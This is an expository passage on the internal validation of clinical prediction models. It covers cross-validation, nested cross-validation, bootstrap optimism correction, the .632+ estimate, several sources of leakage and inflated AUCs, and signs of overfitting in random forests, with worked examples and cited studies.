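In a small cohort, the result depends heavily on how the patients happen to fall into folds. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, took one small dataset on Down syndrome screening and one on emergency caesarean delivery, each with about 5 events per variable. They ran each method 50 times on the same patients:

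| Method | Range of AUCs, Down syndrome | Range of AUCs, caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.805 to 0.964 | 0.594 to 0.773 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, average of 20 repetitions | 0.869 to 0.901 | 0.669 to 0.707 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.876 to 0.893 | 0.686 to 0.700 |

A team that ran ten-fold cross-validation once on the caesarean data could have reported anything from a nearly useless model to a fairly good one. Repeating it with 20 different divisions of the data removes most of this variation but requires building 200 models instead of ten.

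Leave-one-out cross-validation tests on one patient at a time, and it estimates the AUC poorly. A model with no features shows why, because it predicts the event rate in its development data for every patient. In the example cohort, when the patient left out had the event, 299 of the other 2,999 patients had it, so the predicted risk is 9.97%. When the patient left out did not have the event, 300 of the others did, so the predicted risk is 10.00%. Every patient with the event therefore gets a lower risk than every patient without it, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. The distortion is much smaller when the features are useful, but Smith and colleagues still found the estimates too low in both of their clinical examples. Leaving out one patient with the event and one without it each time avoids the problem, but the example cohort has 810,000 such pairs, and each needs its own model.

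### Choosing settings and scoring the model

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use cross-validation both to estimate performance and to choose settings such as the penalty λ in ridge or lasso. One run can't safely do both, because if researchers try 50 values of λ and report the best cross-validated AUC, that AUC is probably the highest partly by luck.

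Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs. With five folds in each loop, the steps are:

1. Set aside one of five outer folds, which has 600 patients.
2. In the other 2,400 patients, run a five-fold cross-validation for every value of λ and pick the best value. This is the inner loop.
3. Fit a model with that λ to all 2,400 patients and score it on the 600.
4. Repeat this for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

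Researchers choose the settings in the inner loop and score the result in the outer loop, so no model is tested on patients whose data helped to choose its λ. With 50 values of λ, this takes 1,255 model fits. The five outer folds may well produce different values of λ. This is not a problem, because the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of λ. To get the final model, researchers run the inner search once more on all 3,000 patients.

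*Immune hub genes and a proof-of-concept prognostic signature in EBV-associated gastric carcinoma* gives a recent example of this design. An inner loop tuned the lasso penalty, and all the performance figures came from the outer folds. Nested cross-validation is still uncommon in some fields. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that 7% of studies used it, 31% used ordinary k-fold cross-validation and 21% used a single split. About a quarter of the studies had more features than training samples.

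### Why the spread across folds is misleading

The ten AUCs from ten-fold cross-validation are not independent. Any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training folds, and each patient used to test one model is also used to train the other nine. Confidence intervals based on fold-level standard errors, such as those in the gastric cancer study, treat the AUCs as independent and therefore tend to be too narrow.

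Treating patients' prediction errors as independent can make intervals for a model's error rate too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 patients with 1,000 features, only four of them useful, and fitted a lasso with a fixed penalty. They calculated 90% intervals for the misclassification rate from the patients' individual prediction errors, assuming those errors were independent. The intervals missed the true rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

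Very small correlations can have this effect. If every pair of patients' errors has the same correlation r, the variance of the average over 90 patients is 1 + 89r times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.019 is enough to multiply the variance by 2.65. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from the same run, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of its own variance.

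Bates and colleagues therefore repeat the whole cross-validation on subsets of the data. They set one fold aside, cross-validate within the rest and compare the resulting estimate with the error in the fold they set aside. The squared difference combines the error of cross-validation with chance variation in that fold, so they subtract an estimate of the chance variation. In a simulation much like the first, this cut the share of intervals that missed from 28% to 13%. They also call their method nested cross-validation, although its inner loop measures uncertainty rather than choosing settings. With ten folds and their 200 random divisions, it takes about 20,000 model fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce this computation. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) extends the method to survival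 models, where the simple intervals are again too narrow.

Cross-validation comes closer to estimating the average performance of models built in the same way on other cohorts of the same size than the performance of the researchers' own model. In the same work, Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with the patients' features fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The estimate therefore would not reveal that a cohort had produced an unusually bad model. Their proof also covers bootstrap estimates. In their simulations of logistic and penalised regression, the estimated and true errors were only weakly related.

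### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap estimates the optimism itself and subtracts it from the apparent performance. Collins and colleagues set out the procedure, which researchers often call Harrell's bias correction after the statistician Frank Harrell:

1. Build the model on all 3,000 patients and measure its apparent AUC.
2. Draw 3,000 patients at random from the cohort with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
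3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step that produced the original model.
4. Measure the new model's AUC in its own bootstrap sample and in the original cohort, and subtract the second from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times and average the differences. This average is the estimated optimism.
6. Subtract it from the apparent AUC.

Suppose the apparent AUC is 0.77, and the bootstrap models average 0.79 in their own samples and 0.75 in the original cohort. The optimism is 0.79 − 0.75 = 0.04, and the corrected AUC is 0.77 − 0.04 = 0.73. The earlier approximation gives almost the same numbers. The bootstrap models score above 0.77 in their own samples because redrawing the patients adds more chance patterns to those already in the cohort. Researchers then discard the bootstrap models and keep the original, which was fitted to data from every patient.

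Correcting for optimism can remove most of a larger model's apparent advantage. In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021) fitted two logistic regressions to data from the 2,188 heart attack patients described earlier. Going from eight features to 17 raised the apparent AUC from 0.819 to 0.832, but raised the corrected AUC only from 0.810 to 0.811.

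The same steps correct the calibration slope. An ordinary logistic regression always has an apparent slope of 1, so if the bootstrap models have an average slope of 0.84 in the original cohort, the optimism is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 and the corrected slope is 0.84. Researchers can then use 0.84 as the uniform shrinkage factor. A ridge model needs the full calculation because its apparent slope is usually above 1. If its apparent slope is 1.10, and the bootstrap models have an average slope of 1.12 in their own samples and 0.98 in the cohort, the optimism is 1.12 − 0.98 = 0.14 and the corrected slope is 1.10 − 0.14 = 0.96.

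Calculating a confidence interval for a corrected slope is harder. In *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020), Noma and colleagues proposed repeating the entire correction in many bootstrap samples and measuring how much the corrected value varies. Takano, Nishida and colleagues show why this fails for the slope in ordinary logistic regression in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026). Because the apparent slope is always 1, the corrected slope hardly varies, however uncertain the model's true slope is. In their simulations with 40 events per variable, the 95% intervals from Noma's method contained the true slope only about 15% to 20% of the time.

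Takano and colleagues instead measure the difference between the corrected value in each bootstrap sample and that bootstrap model's slope in the original cohort. For the 17-feature heart attack model, Noma's method gives an interval of 0.877 to 0.924 and theirs gives 0.755 to 1.053. The wider interval is more believable because an eight-feature model from the same 2,188 patients had a slope of 0.72 in the rest of the trial.

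The full method drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and 100 more from each, which took about 100,000 model fits. A shortcut uses only the ordinary bootstrap. It subtracts each sample's optimism from the apparent performance and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The shortcut came close to the full method at moderate to high numbers of events per variable, but its intervals could be too narrow at low ones. The example cohort has 6 events per parameter, which is low enough that the shortcut calls for some caution.

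### When the ordinary correction is too weak

A bootstrap sample from a cohort of 3,000 patients contains only about 1,896 different patients (63.2%). When researchers test a bootstrap model on the original cohort, they are testing it mostly on patients used to train it. This matters little for a logistic regression with a reasonable number of events. A random forest with deep trees can fit its training patients almost perfectly, so it scores well on the original cohort because that cohort includes them.

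Two alternatives, both developed by the statistician Bradley Efron (the later one with Robert Tibshirani), use the patients left out of each bootstrap sample. The .632 estimate is a fixed mixture:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent AUC + 0.632 × average AUC in left-out patients

The AUC in left-out patients is somewhat too low by itself, because each model has learned from only 63.2% of the cohort. Mixing in the apparent AUC compensates, but it compensates too much when the apparent AUC is wildly inflated. The .632+ estimate reduces the weight on the apparent AUC as overfitting gets worse:

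R = (apparent AUC − left-out AUC) / (apparent AUC − 0.5)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × apparent AUC + w × left-out AUC

R is 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when the model does no better than chance in left-out patients. The invented figures below compare the logistic regression with a forest that has memorised its training data:

| | Logistic regression | Deep random forest |
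|---|---|---|
| Apparent AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap models in their own samples | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap models in the original cohort | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Bootstrap models in left-out patients | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary correction | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| .632 estimate | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| .632+ estimate | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The three estimates agree for the regression but range from 0.77 to 0.93 for the forest, although both models perform equally well in new patients. Even the .632+ estimate is probably too high here, and cross-validation is the safer choice.

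The suicide study found a milder version of this problem. For the forest trained on all the development data, bootstrap correction gave an AUC of 0.88 and cross-validation gave 0.83. The forest trained on half of the patients had an AUC of 0.85 in the other half, and both forests had 0.81 in the later visits. Some of the drop to 0.81 may reflect changes in patients and care over time, but that can't explain why the bootstrap estimate was higher than the other two estimates from the same period. Coley and colleagues required tens of thousands of visits in each final branch of a tree, so the forests could not memorise individual visits. The gap would probably have been larger with deeper trees.

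### How the methods compare

The case for the bootstrap in regression goes back to Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*. They drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from a trial with 40,830 heart attack patients, fitted an eight-feature logistic regression to each sample and tested each model on the remaining patients. Splitting the sample gave pessimistic and highly variable estimates of performance. Ten-fold cross-validation had little bias but didn't suit every performance measure. Bootstrapping, which they recommended, gave stable estimates with little bias.

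Later simulations mostly agree, except in very small samples. Iba and colleagues ran 80 scenarios with 3 to 40 events per variable and seven ways of building a regression model, including stepwise selection, ridge and lasso. From about 10 events per variable, the ordinary correction, the .632 and the .632+ all worked well. At 3 to 5 events per variable, the results depended on how common the event was. With eight features and half the patients having the event, the ordinary correction and the .632 estimate were typically 0.03 to 0.04 too high. When 6% had the event, they were at most 0.01 too high. The same number of events requires more patients when the event is rarer, so 3 events for each of eight features requires 48 patients in the first case and 384 in the second.

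The .632+ estimate usually had the smallest bias in these small samples, but it varied more between samples. With ridge and lasso, its total error was sometimes larger than that of the other two. Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the bootstrap and repeated cross-validation in their simulations. At 5 or fewer events per variable, the bootstrap tended to be too optimistic and cross-validation slightly too pessimistic, but the bootstrap often had the lower mean squared error.

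With thousands of features, the choice of method matters much more. Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025), in *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, simulated head and neck cancer patients with 15,000 gene activity measurements, 200 of them related to relapse or death. With the true coefficients, a model would have reached an AUC of 0.82 at three years. The table gives the average estimate for lasso-like models, with its SD over 100 simulated cohorts in brackets:

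| Method | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 split | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.58 (0.04) |
| Bootstrap models tested on the original data | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| .632+ | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.56 (0.02) |
| Repeated five-fold cross-validation | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.03) |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Average AUC in new simulated patients | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With 100 patients, the models were worthless, but the bootstrap estimate matched the best AUC that any model could have reached. Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues call this method the conventional bootstrap, but it leaves out the subtraction in Harrell's correction, which is like reporting 0.75 instead of 0.73 in the invented example. The study therefore doesn't show how badly Harrell's correction would do with 15,000 features. It supports their recommendation of cross-validation for such data, since both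 versions of cross-validation came within 0.03 of the true AUC with 1,000 patients.

For a regression model in the example cohort, either 500 bootstrap samples or ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times would work well. The earlier approximation suggests that the bootstrap would leave the AUC only about 0.004 too high. For a random forest or a boosted model, repeated cross-validation is safer, with an inner loop if the researchers tune any settings.

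### Repeating every step that used the outcome

All these methods estimate the optimism of whatever procedure the researchers repeat. If they chose eight features by p-value and then bootstrap only the final regression, the estimate leaves out the optimism from selecting the features. They have to repeat every step that used the outcome in each fold or bootstrap sample. That includes screening features, choosing cut-offs and curve shapes, tuning penalties, picking the best of several algorithms, and using the outcome to fill in missing values.

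*Diagnostic value of bronchoalveolar lavage fluid cytokine and lymphocyte profiles*, a 2026 study of lung infections in patients with lymphoma, follows this rule by repeating the handling of missing data, the feature selection and the model fitting in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. In the suicide study, Coley and colleagues were less strict. They chose the random forest's settings once, on the full data, and reused them in every bootstrap sample. This probably added little to the error because they had only 12 combinations to choose from.

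Some steps are hard to repeat because a person made them by eye, such as deciding from a graph that the effect of age was curved. Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge this limitation of the bootstrap. Researchers can avoid it by fixing such choices before they look at the outcomes, or by writing them as rules a computer can follow. Choices that ignore the outcome don't need to be repeated when estimating optimism.

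When researchers tune λ by cross-validation inside a bootstrap sample, copies of one patient can land in different folds, so the model is partly tested on a patient it was trained on. This favours too small a penalty. Keeping all copies of a patient in the same fold prevents this problem. Several records from one patient can cause the same problem. In the suicide study one person could have many visits, so Coley and colleagues resampled people rather than visits.

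Even a perfect internal validation estimates performance only for patients like those in the cohort. Suppose the example cohort comes from a hospital where doctors order a certain blood test only when they are already worried. Having the test then predicts the event in every fold and every bootstrap sample, and the corrected AUC rightly includes its contribution. In a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, having the test would no longer distinguish between patients, and the model would lose that part of its performance. No analysis of the original 3,000 records could detect this loss.

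## How leakage and repeated choices inflate internal test results

A test set or cross-validation fold gives a fair estimate of a model's performance only if its patients had no influence on the model. Researchers often exclude those patients when they fit the final coefficients, but use them earlier to choose features, settings or an algorithm. The model then picks up chance patterns in the test patients as well as the training patients, so it scores well on both and worse on new patients. This is a form of leakage, where information from the test patients, or from after the moment of prediction, reaches the model while researchers build it.

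### Selecting features before cross-validation

Suppose the researchers screen 50 features in all 3,000 patients, keep the ten most strongly related to the outcome and run ten-fold cross-validation on those ten. The screening has already used data from the patients in every test fold. If a useless blood test happened to run high in patients with the event across the whole cohort, it also did so, on average, in each fold. The model learns this chance pattern from nine folds, and the same pattern tends to appear in the tenth, so cross-validation overstates how well the model predicts.

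Studies of gene activity measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, so they often made the mistake of selecting genes on the whole dataset before cross-validating. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined a dataset of 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples with 2,000 genes. When they selected genes on all 62 samples and then cross-validated, a three-gene model had an error rate of 6.5%. When they repeated the selection inside every fold, the error rate levelled off at about 15%. In a leukaemia dataset, where the two classes were easier to tell apart, the same change raised the error rate from zero to about 5%.

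They then shuffled the tumour and normal labels at random, so that no gene could help predict them. With 128 genes selected using all the samples, the cross-validated error was still close to zero, and with only eight genes it was about 10%. Repeating the selection within each fold gave an error of 40% to 45%, about what guessing would achieve.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) warned of the same problem in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. They simulated 20 patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each and split them arbitrarily into two classes of ten, as Simon (2003) describes in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. Without cross-validation, 98.2% of the simulated datasets produced a model that misclassified no one. Cross-validating only after the genes had been selected barely helped, and 90.2%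 still showed no errors. When gene selection was repeated within each round of cross-validation, the median rose to 11 errors out of 20, but results ranged from 0 to 20. Correct cross-validation removed the bias, but with 20 patients a model with no predictive value could still score perfectly by chance.

Simon also describes a real study that used gene activity to predict whether breast cancer would spread within five years. Among the 44 women whose cancer did not spread, the model misclassified 12 (27%) under faulty cross-validation and 18 (41%) under correct cross-validation. The investigators reported both figures, but the 41% appeared only in an online supplement and got less attention.

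With dozens of features instead of thousands, the inflation is smaller but doesn't disappear. The approximation used earlier for 50 noise features can be extended to this case. Let k be the number of features kept and v the squared gap that chance typically produces between patients with and without the event, which is 0.0037 in the example cohort. Let m be the average squared gap of the features kept, divided by v. In ten-fold cross-validation after selection, the distance between the groups in held-out patients is roughly

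√(k × v) × (m − 1) / √(m + 0.11)

Without selection m is 1, so the distance is zero and the AUC is 0.50, as it should be. Keeping the best ten of 50 noise features makes m about 3.2, and keeping the best ten of 5,000 makes it about 11.4. The table gives the resulting AUCs for features that are all useless:

| Noise features screened, ten kept | 3,000 patients: apparent AUC | 3,000 patients: cross-validated after selection | 300 patients: apparent AUC | 300 patients: cross-validated after selection |
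|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

In the example cohort, the mistake would make 50 useless features look slightly useful. In the version with 300 patients and 30 events, it would produce an AUC of 0.70 from useless features, which many papers would call acceptable. This kind of cross-validation removes less of the inflation as researchers screen more features.

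In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to confirm that selecting from just 50 features can inflate accuracy. They generated 50 noise features for between 20 and 1,000 people, half in each class. When they selected features using everyone's data, the cross-validated accuracy was significantly above the 50% expected by chance at every sample size. When they made ten of the features informative, the inflation was smaller but still present. Below about 60 people, selecting features on everyone's data often produced an accuracy of 100%.

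To avoid the problem, researchers must repeat the screening in every fold instead of fixing one list of features using all the data. The ten lists will differ, and the validation has to include that variation in what it measures. The R package *nestedcv* automatically does the screening inside the cross-validation loops.

### Tuning and scoring on the same folds

One run of cross-validation can't safely both choose a setting such as λ and estimate performance, because the winning score tends to be too good. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first clearly separating these two uses in the 1970s. He called them "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment".

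Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, explain the bias with a simple case. Suppose K settings are equally good, and each one's estimated error is as likely to fall below the true error as above it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest of them falls below the true error is

1 − (1/2)^K

With ten settings this is 99.9%. Researchers who report the lowest error are then almost certain to report one that is too low.

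One simulation study measured the bias from choosing a model's settings by cross-validation and then reporting the error from that same cross-validation. It used datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 noise features, where the true error was always 50%. For shrunken centroids, a method that assigns each patient to the class with the nearer average profile, the best setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two settings to tune, the average was 41.7%, even though features were selected inside the cross-validation loop. Nested cross-validation gave 54.2% for shrunken centroids, which is slightly pessimistic because each model had one sample fewer to learn from.

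The bias is usually much smaller in larger datasets with fewer features. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compares tuning a flexible classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them separately in each fold. It uses 13 benchmark datasets with between 2 and 60 features, most with several hundred records or more. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on every dataset. On a breast cancer dataset with 277 records, the rate was 26.3%, compared with 27.5% when tuning in each fold. On the other 12, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.54 percentage points.

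A difference that small rarely matters to a doctor, but it can decide which algorithm looks best. Three algorithms that Cawley and Talbot compared on the breast cancer data had error rates within about 0.2 points of each other when properly tuned. A team that tuned its own method on all the data but tuned a rival's correctly could therefore conclude that its own was better when there was no real difference.

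Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. In simulated samples of 64 records, Cawley and Talbot adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. The error in new data fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, while the cross-validated error kept falling. Nested cross-validation would measure the worse performance accurately but not prevent it. Cawley and Talbot suggest stopping the search early or penalising extreme settings.

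Vabalas and colleagues compared the two mistakes by moving either tuning or feature selection outside the validation loop. When they tuned a support vector machine on all the data but selected features correctly, accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes. With logistic regression, this happened at only 2% of sample sizes, no more than expected by chance. Feature selection caused much worse leakage than tuning in their simulations, although they note that tuning could matter more for models that don't rely on feature selection.

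The number of features to keep is also a setting. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder version of the selection leak, in which researchers rank genes on the training samples alone but use the validation samples to decide which subset performs best. The winning subset's validation score is too high, for the same reason as with λ.

### Reporting the best of several models

Researchers also inflate the AUC when they fit a logistic regression, a random forest, a boosted model and several others, test them all on one held-out set and report the highest AUC. Suppose ten models are equally good and each AUC has a standard error of 0.03, which is about right for a test set of 900 patients with 90 events. If their errors were independent, the highest AUC would be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 0.05. With a true AUC of 0.73, the reported AUC would therefore average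 about 0.78.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models face the same test patients. If that set happens to contain many patients who are easy to rank, all ten AUCs rise together, and this shared luck gives none of them an advantage. Only the luck that differs between models affects the choice. For errors with correlation r, the average inflation is

1.54 × 0.03 × √(1 − r)

The multiplier 1.54 is for ten models and changes with their number:

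| Equally good models compared | Inflation of the best AUC, independent errors | Inflation, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.030 |

Choosing among models that predict similar risks for each patient causes less inflation, because their errors are highly correlated. The errors of ten versions of penalised regression might have a correlation of 0.95 or more, which would cut the inflation to about 0.01. For the same reason, tuning λ alone in the example cohort should do little harm. The inflation also shrinks when one model is clearly better than the rest, since researchers would probably have chosen it anyway. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, notes that selection bias can be negligible when researchers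 compare only a few stable models.

Trying different random splits is more harmful because it changes the test patients, so the results vary more by chance. In the example cohort, the AUC of an unchanged model would vary between random 900-patient test sets with an SD of about 0.025. The best AUC from 100 splits would then be about 0.06 too high. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation and keeping the best run can inflate results in the same way in small datasets, such as the caesarean data described earlier.

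Researchers can compare as many models as they like within the development data, provided they choose one before looking at the test set. Simon gives the example of an international lymphoma study that used two-thirds of its samples to try several kinds of model. The collaborators examined the remaining third only after agreeing on one fully specified model, and they made no changes afterward.

### Records that cross the split

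A random split can leak information even if researchers fit and choose everything using only the training data, because the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets.

Suppose 100 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, each make ten voice recordings. The recorded features identify a person's voice but have nothing to do with the disease. If researchers divide the 1,000 recordings at random into ten folds, each test recording has about eight others from the same person in the training data. A model that finds the most similar recording and copies its diagnosis will be right almost every time. If the researchers keep all of a person's recordings in the same fold, the model's accuracy falls to about 50%. The same problem arises with repeated hospital admissions, several scans of one tumour or two eyes of one patient. *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely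 Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers*, a review of studies using wearable sensors, describes cross-validation by observation instead of by participant as common but methodologically flawed.

When an outcome is rare, some researchers oversample by copying the patients who had it until the two groups are the same size. In the example cohort, that means nine copies of each of the 300 patients with the event. If they copy before splitting the data, almost every test patient with the event has an exact double in the training data, which a forest with deep trees can memorise. A popular variant called SMOTE creates artificial patients by blending the features of similar real ones, so a blend of a training patient and a test patient can also leak information between the two sets.

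Copying patients with the rare outcome only within the training folds keeps the copies from leaking into the test fold, but Collins and colleagues advise against oversampling altogether. They argue that a rare outcome is not a fault in the data and that balancing the groups makes the cohort less representative. Oversampling also distorts calibration. Raising the ratio of events to non-events ninefold multiplies the predicted odds by about nine, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 50%.

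Filling in missing values before the split is often less serious. If researchers replace a missing blood test result with the average of all 3,000 patients, the value will hardly differ from the average of the 2,700 in the training folds. Methods that use the outcome are more dangerous. Suppose the software fills each gap with the average for patients with the same outcome, say 5.3 for those with the event and 5.2 for the rest. A decision tree can then identify the outcome of every patient with a missing test from the filled-in value, even if the test itself is useless. Researchers should estimate the filling-in rule from the training patients and apply it to the test patients without using their outcomes, because a doctor would not know the outcome of a new patient.

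### Features recorded after the outcome

Some features reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) list several ways to inflate an AUC, including using blood tests taken after the outcome. Researchers can easily do this by accident because hospital databases often store a whole admission as a single row.

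Suppose doctors give a drug to 60% of patients who have the event, after diagnosing it, and to 2% of other patients for unrelated reasons. The AUC of a yes/no feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two proportions, so the drug alone would have an AUC of 0.79. That is higher than the 50-parameter model's AUC of about 0.73 in new patients. But when doctors need the prediction, they haven't yet diagnosed the event, so no patient has received the drug because of that diagnosis.

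Nested cross-validation can't detect this leak because the drug predicts the event equally well in every fold. A test on old records from another hospital can also miss it if that hospital's database has the same structure. Researchers have to set the moment of prediction, such as two hours after admission, and check when each value became available. They also need to look for indirect traces of the outcome, such as a transfer to a specialist ward.

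### Selection across studies

Leaks and lucky choices leave patterns in the published literature, one of which is that smaller studies report better results. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Reported accuracy fell as samples grew (its correlation with the logarithm of sample size was −0.70). They describe an earlier meta-analysis by Gaël Varoquaux that found the same pattern in brain imaging studies of various diseases. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) found it again in 51 models that used speech to detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment.

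If every study had validated its model correctly and published the result, reported accuracy should rise with sample size rather than fall, because models learn more from more patients. In the simulations with ten informative features, correctly estimated accuracy rose until it levelled off at about 77% with around 700 people.

Vabalas and colleagues suspect that smaller studies report higher accuracy because faulty validation inflates their results most. Berisha and colleagues emphasise that accuracy varies more in small test sets. They cite a study of depression in which accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% in test sets of 100 people and from 35% to 95% in test sets of 20. Variability alone would not make small studies report higher accuracy on average, but it does if unimpressive results stay unpublished. Suppose a model is truly 60% accurate and researchers publish only if they observe at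 least 70%. A quarter of studies with 20 test patients would reach 70% by luck, compared with about one in 400 studies with 200. Faulty validation and selective publication probably both contribute, but the surveys don't show how much each does. Small studies may also recruit more clear-cut cases, which are easier to classify.

Recent reviews of clinical models show similar problems. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 review of models that predict the return of a facial pain disorder after surgery, found 19 AUCs between 0.726 and 0.991, all measured on the patients used to train the models. Many were high and few were low, which the review attributes to publication bias or a small-study effect. A small-study effect can occur even if every team publishes, because apparent AUCs rise as cohorts shrink. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using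 Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2025 review, reports that most studies trained and tested their models on the same database. About half of the AUCs were 0.8 or higher, but the review rated every study at high risk of bias.

The most direct evidence of selective reporting comes from White and colleagues, who used a computer program to extract 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Many researchers call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 good or excellent and above 0.9 outstanding, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. Without selective reporting, the number of AUCs should change smoothly from one value to the next. White and colleagues instead found thousands of unexpected results, with too few values just below 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too many just above. They had excluded values with a single decimal place, so rounding to 0.8, for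 example, doesn't explain the pattern.

The excess of AUCs just above 0.8 also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact or novelty. Rejection by editors is therefore unlikely to fully explain it, though authors may have left disappointing results unsubmitted. The program also collected every kind of AUC, including those from external tests, so the excess can't be attributed to model development alone. The excess reveals only small increases that move an AUC past a threshold. Selecting features outside the loop might raise an AUC from 0.50 to 0.84 without adding to the excess just above 0.8.

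White and colleagues recommend that researchers publish protocols, share data and code, and always disclose how many models they fitted. A protocol does not have to name the final algorithm. Collins and colleagues accept that machine learning studies may have to leave some modelling choices open, as long as the protocol lists them. Researchers who worry about rivals can register the protocol on a platform such as the Open Science Framework and keep the details private until they publish.

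## Signs of overfitting in a model's results

Researchers can check a model for overfitting before publishing it. Most checks reuse the bootstrap samples or folds from internal validation, and all can give false alarms.

### The gap between training and test AUC

The simplest check is to compare the AUC in the development data, which machine learning papers call the training AUC, with the AUC from internal validation. For a regression model, the gap estimates the optimism. In the example cohort, it should be about 0.04 with all 50 parameters. A much larger gap would suggest that the researchers tried more features or curve shapes than they counted. Chance can create or hide a gap when the test set is small, and leakage can hide one by raising the test AUC.

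For random forests, the gap between performance on training data and on new data is misleading. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of six methods for telling five types of ovarian tumour apart. The comparison used an extension of the AUC to several outcomes, on which guessing scores 0.20. In the 5,909 women used for training, the random forest scored 0.93 and the other models scored between 0.47 and 0.70. In 3,199 other women, the forest scored 0.54 and the others between 0.41 and 0.55. The forest was therefore still one of the best models, even though it had by far the largest gap.

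A random forest can have a training AUC of 1 even when its features are useless. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which includes a given patient about 63% of the time. Deep trees keep splitting until each final branch holds very few patients, so a tree that trained on a patient nearly reproduces that patient's outcome. Suppose the features are useless and 10% of patients have the event. A patient with the event gets a risk near 100% from 63% of the trees and about 10% from the rest, which averages 67%. A patient without the event averages about 4%, so the forest separates the two groups in the training data even though it can't predict outcomes in new patients.

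Barreñada and colleagues mapped predicted risks and saw peaks around the events in the training data. Isolated peaks often do little harm, because a new patient rarely has exactly the same predictor values as a training patient. Where many events lie close together, the peaks merge into a region of higher risk.

They then simulated 192 scenarios, training 1,000 forests in each on 200 or 4,000 patients and testing them on 100,000 new ones. The median training AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in most scenarios, but the AUC in new patients was typically only 0.025 below the best possible. This gap was larger in the 114 scenarios where the median training AUC reached 0.99, typically 0.036 compared with 0.013 in the others. Forests with deep trees also did worse than regression in two of three real datasets. For types of stroke, the forest's score fell from 0.89 in training to 0.35 in test patients,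 while regression scored 0.41 in the same patients.

A random forest with a training AUC near 1 may therefore be good or useless. In *A comparison of time to event analysis methods*, a forest for predicting breast cancer had a c-index (the equivalent of the AUC for survival data) of about 0.95 in training but 0.53 in testing, where two regressions scored 0.56 and 0.57. *Explainable machine learning for predicting venous thromboembolism in septic shock patients* defends a training AUC of 0.9999 partly on the grounds that forests resist overfitting and that the trees had at most ten levels. A tree with ten levels can still have 1,024 final branches, so only results in other patients can show whether the forest overfits.

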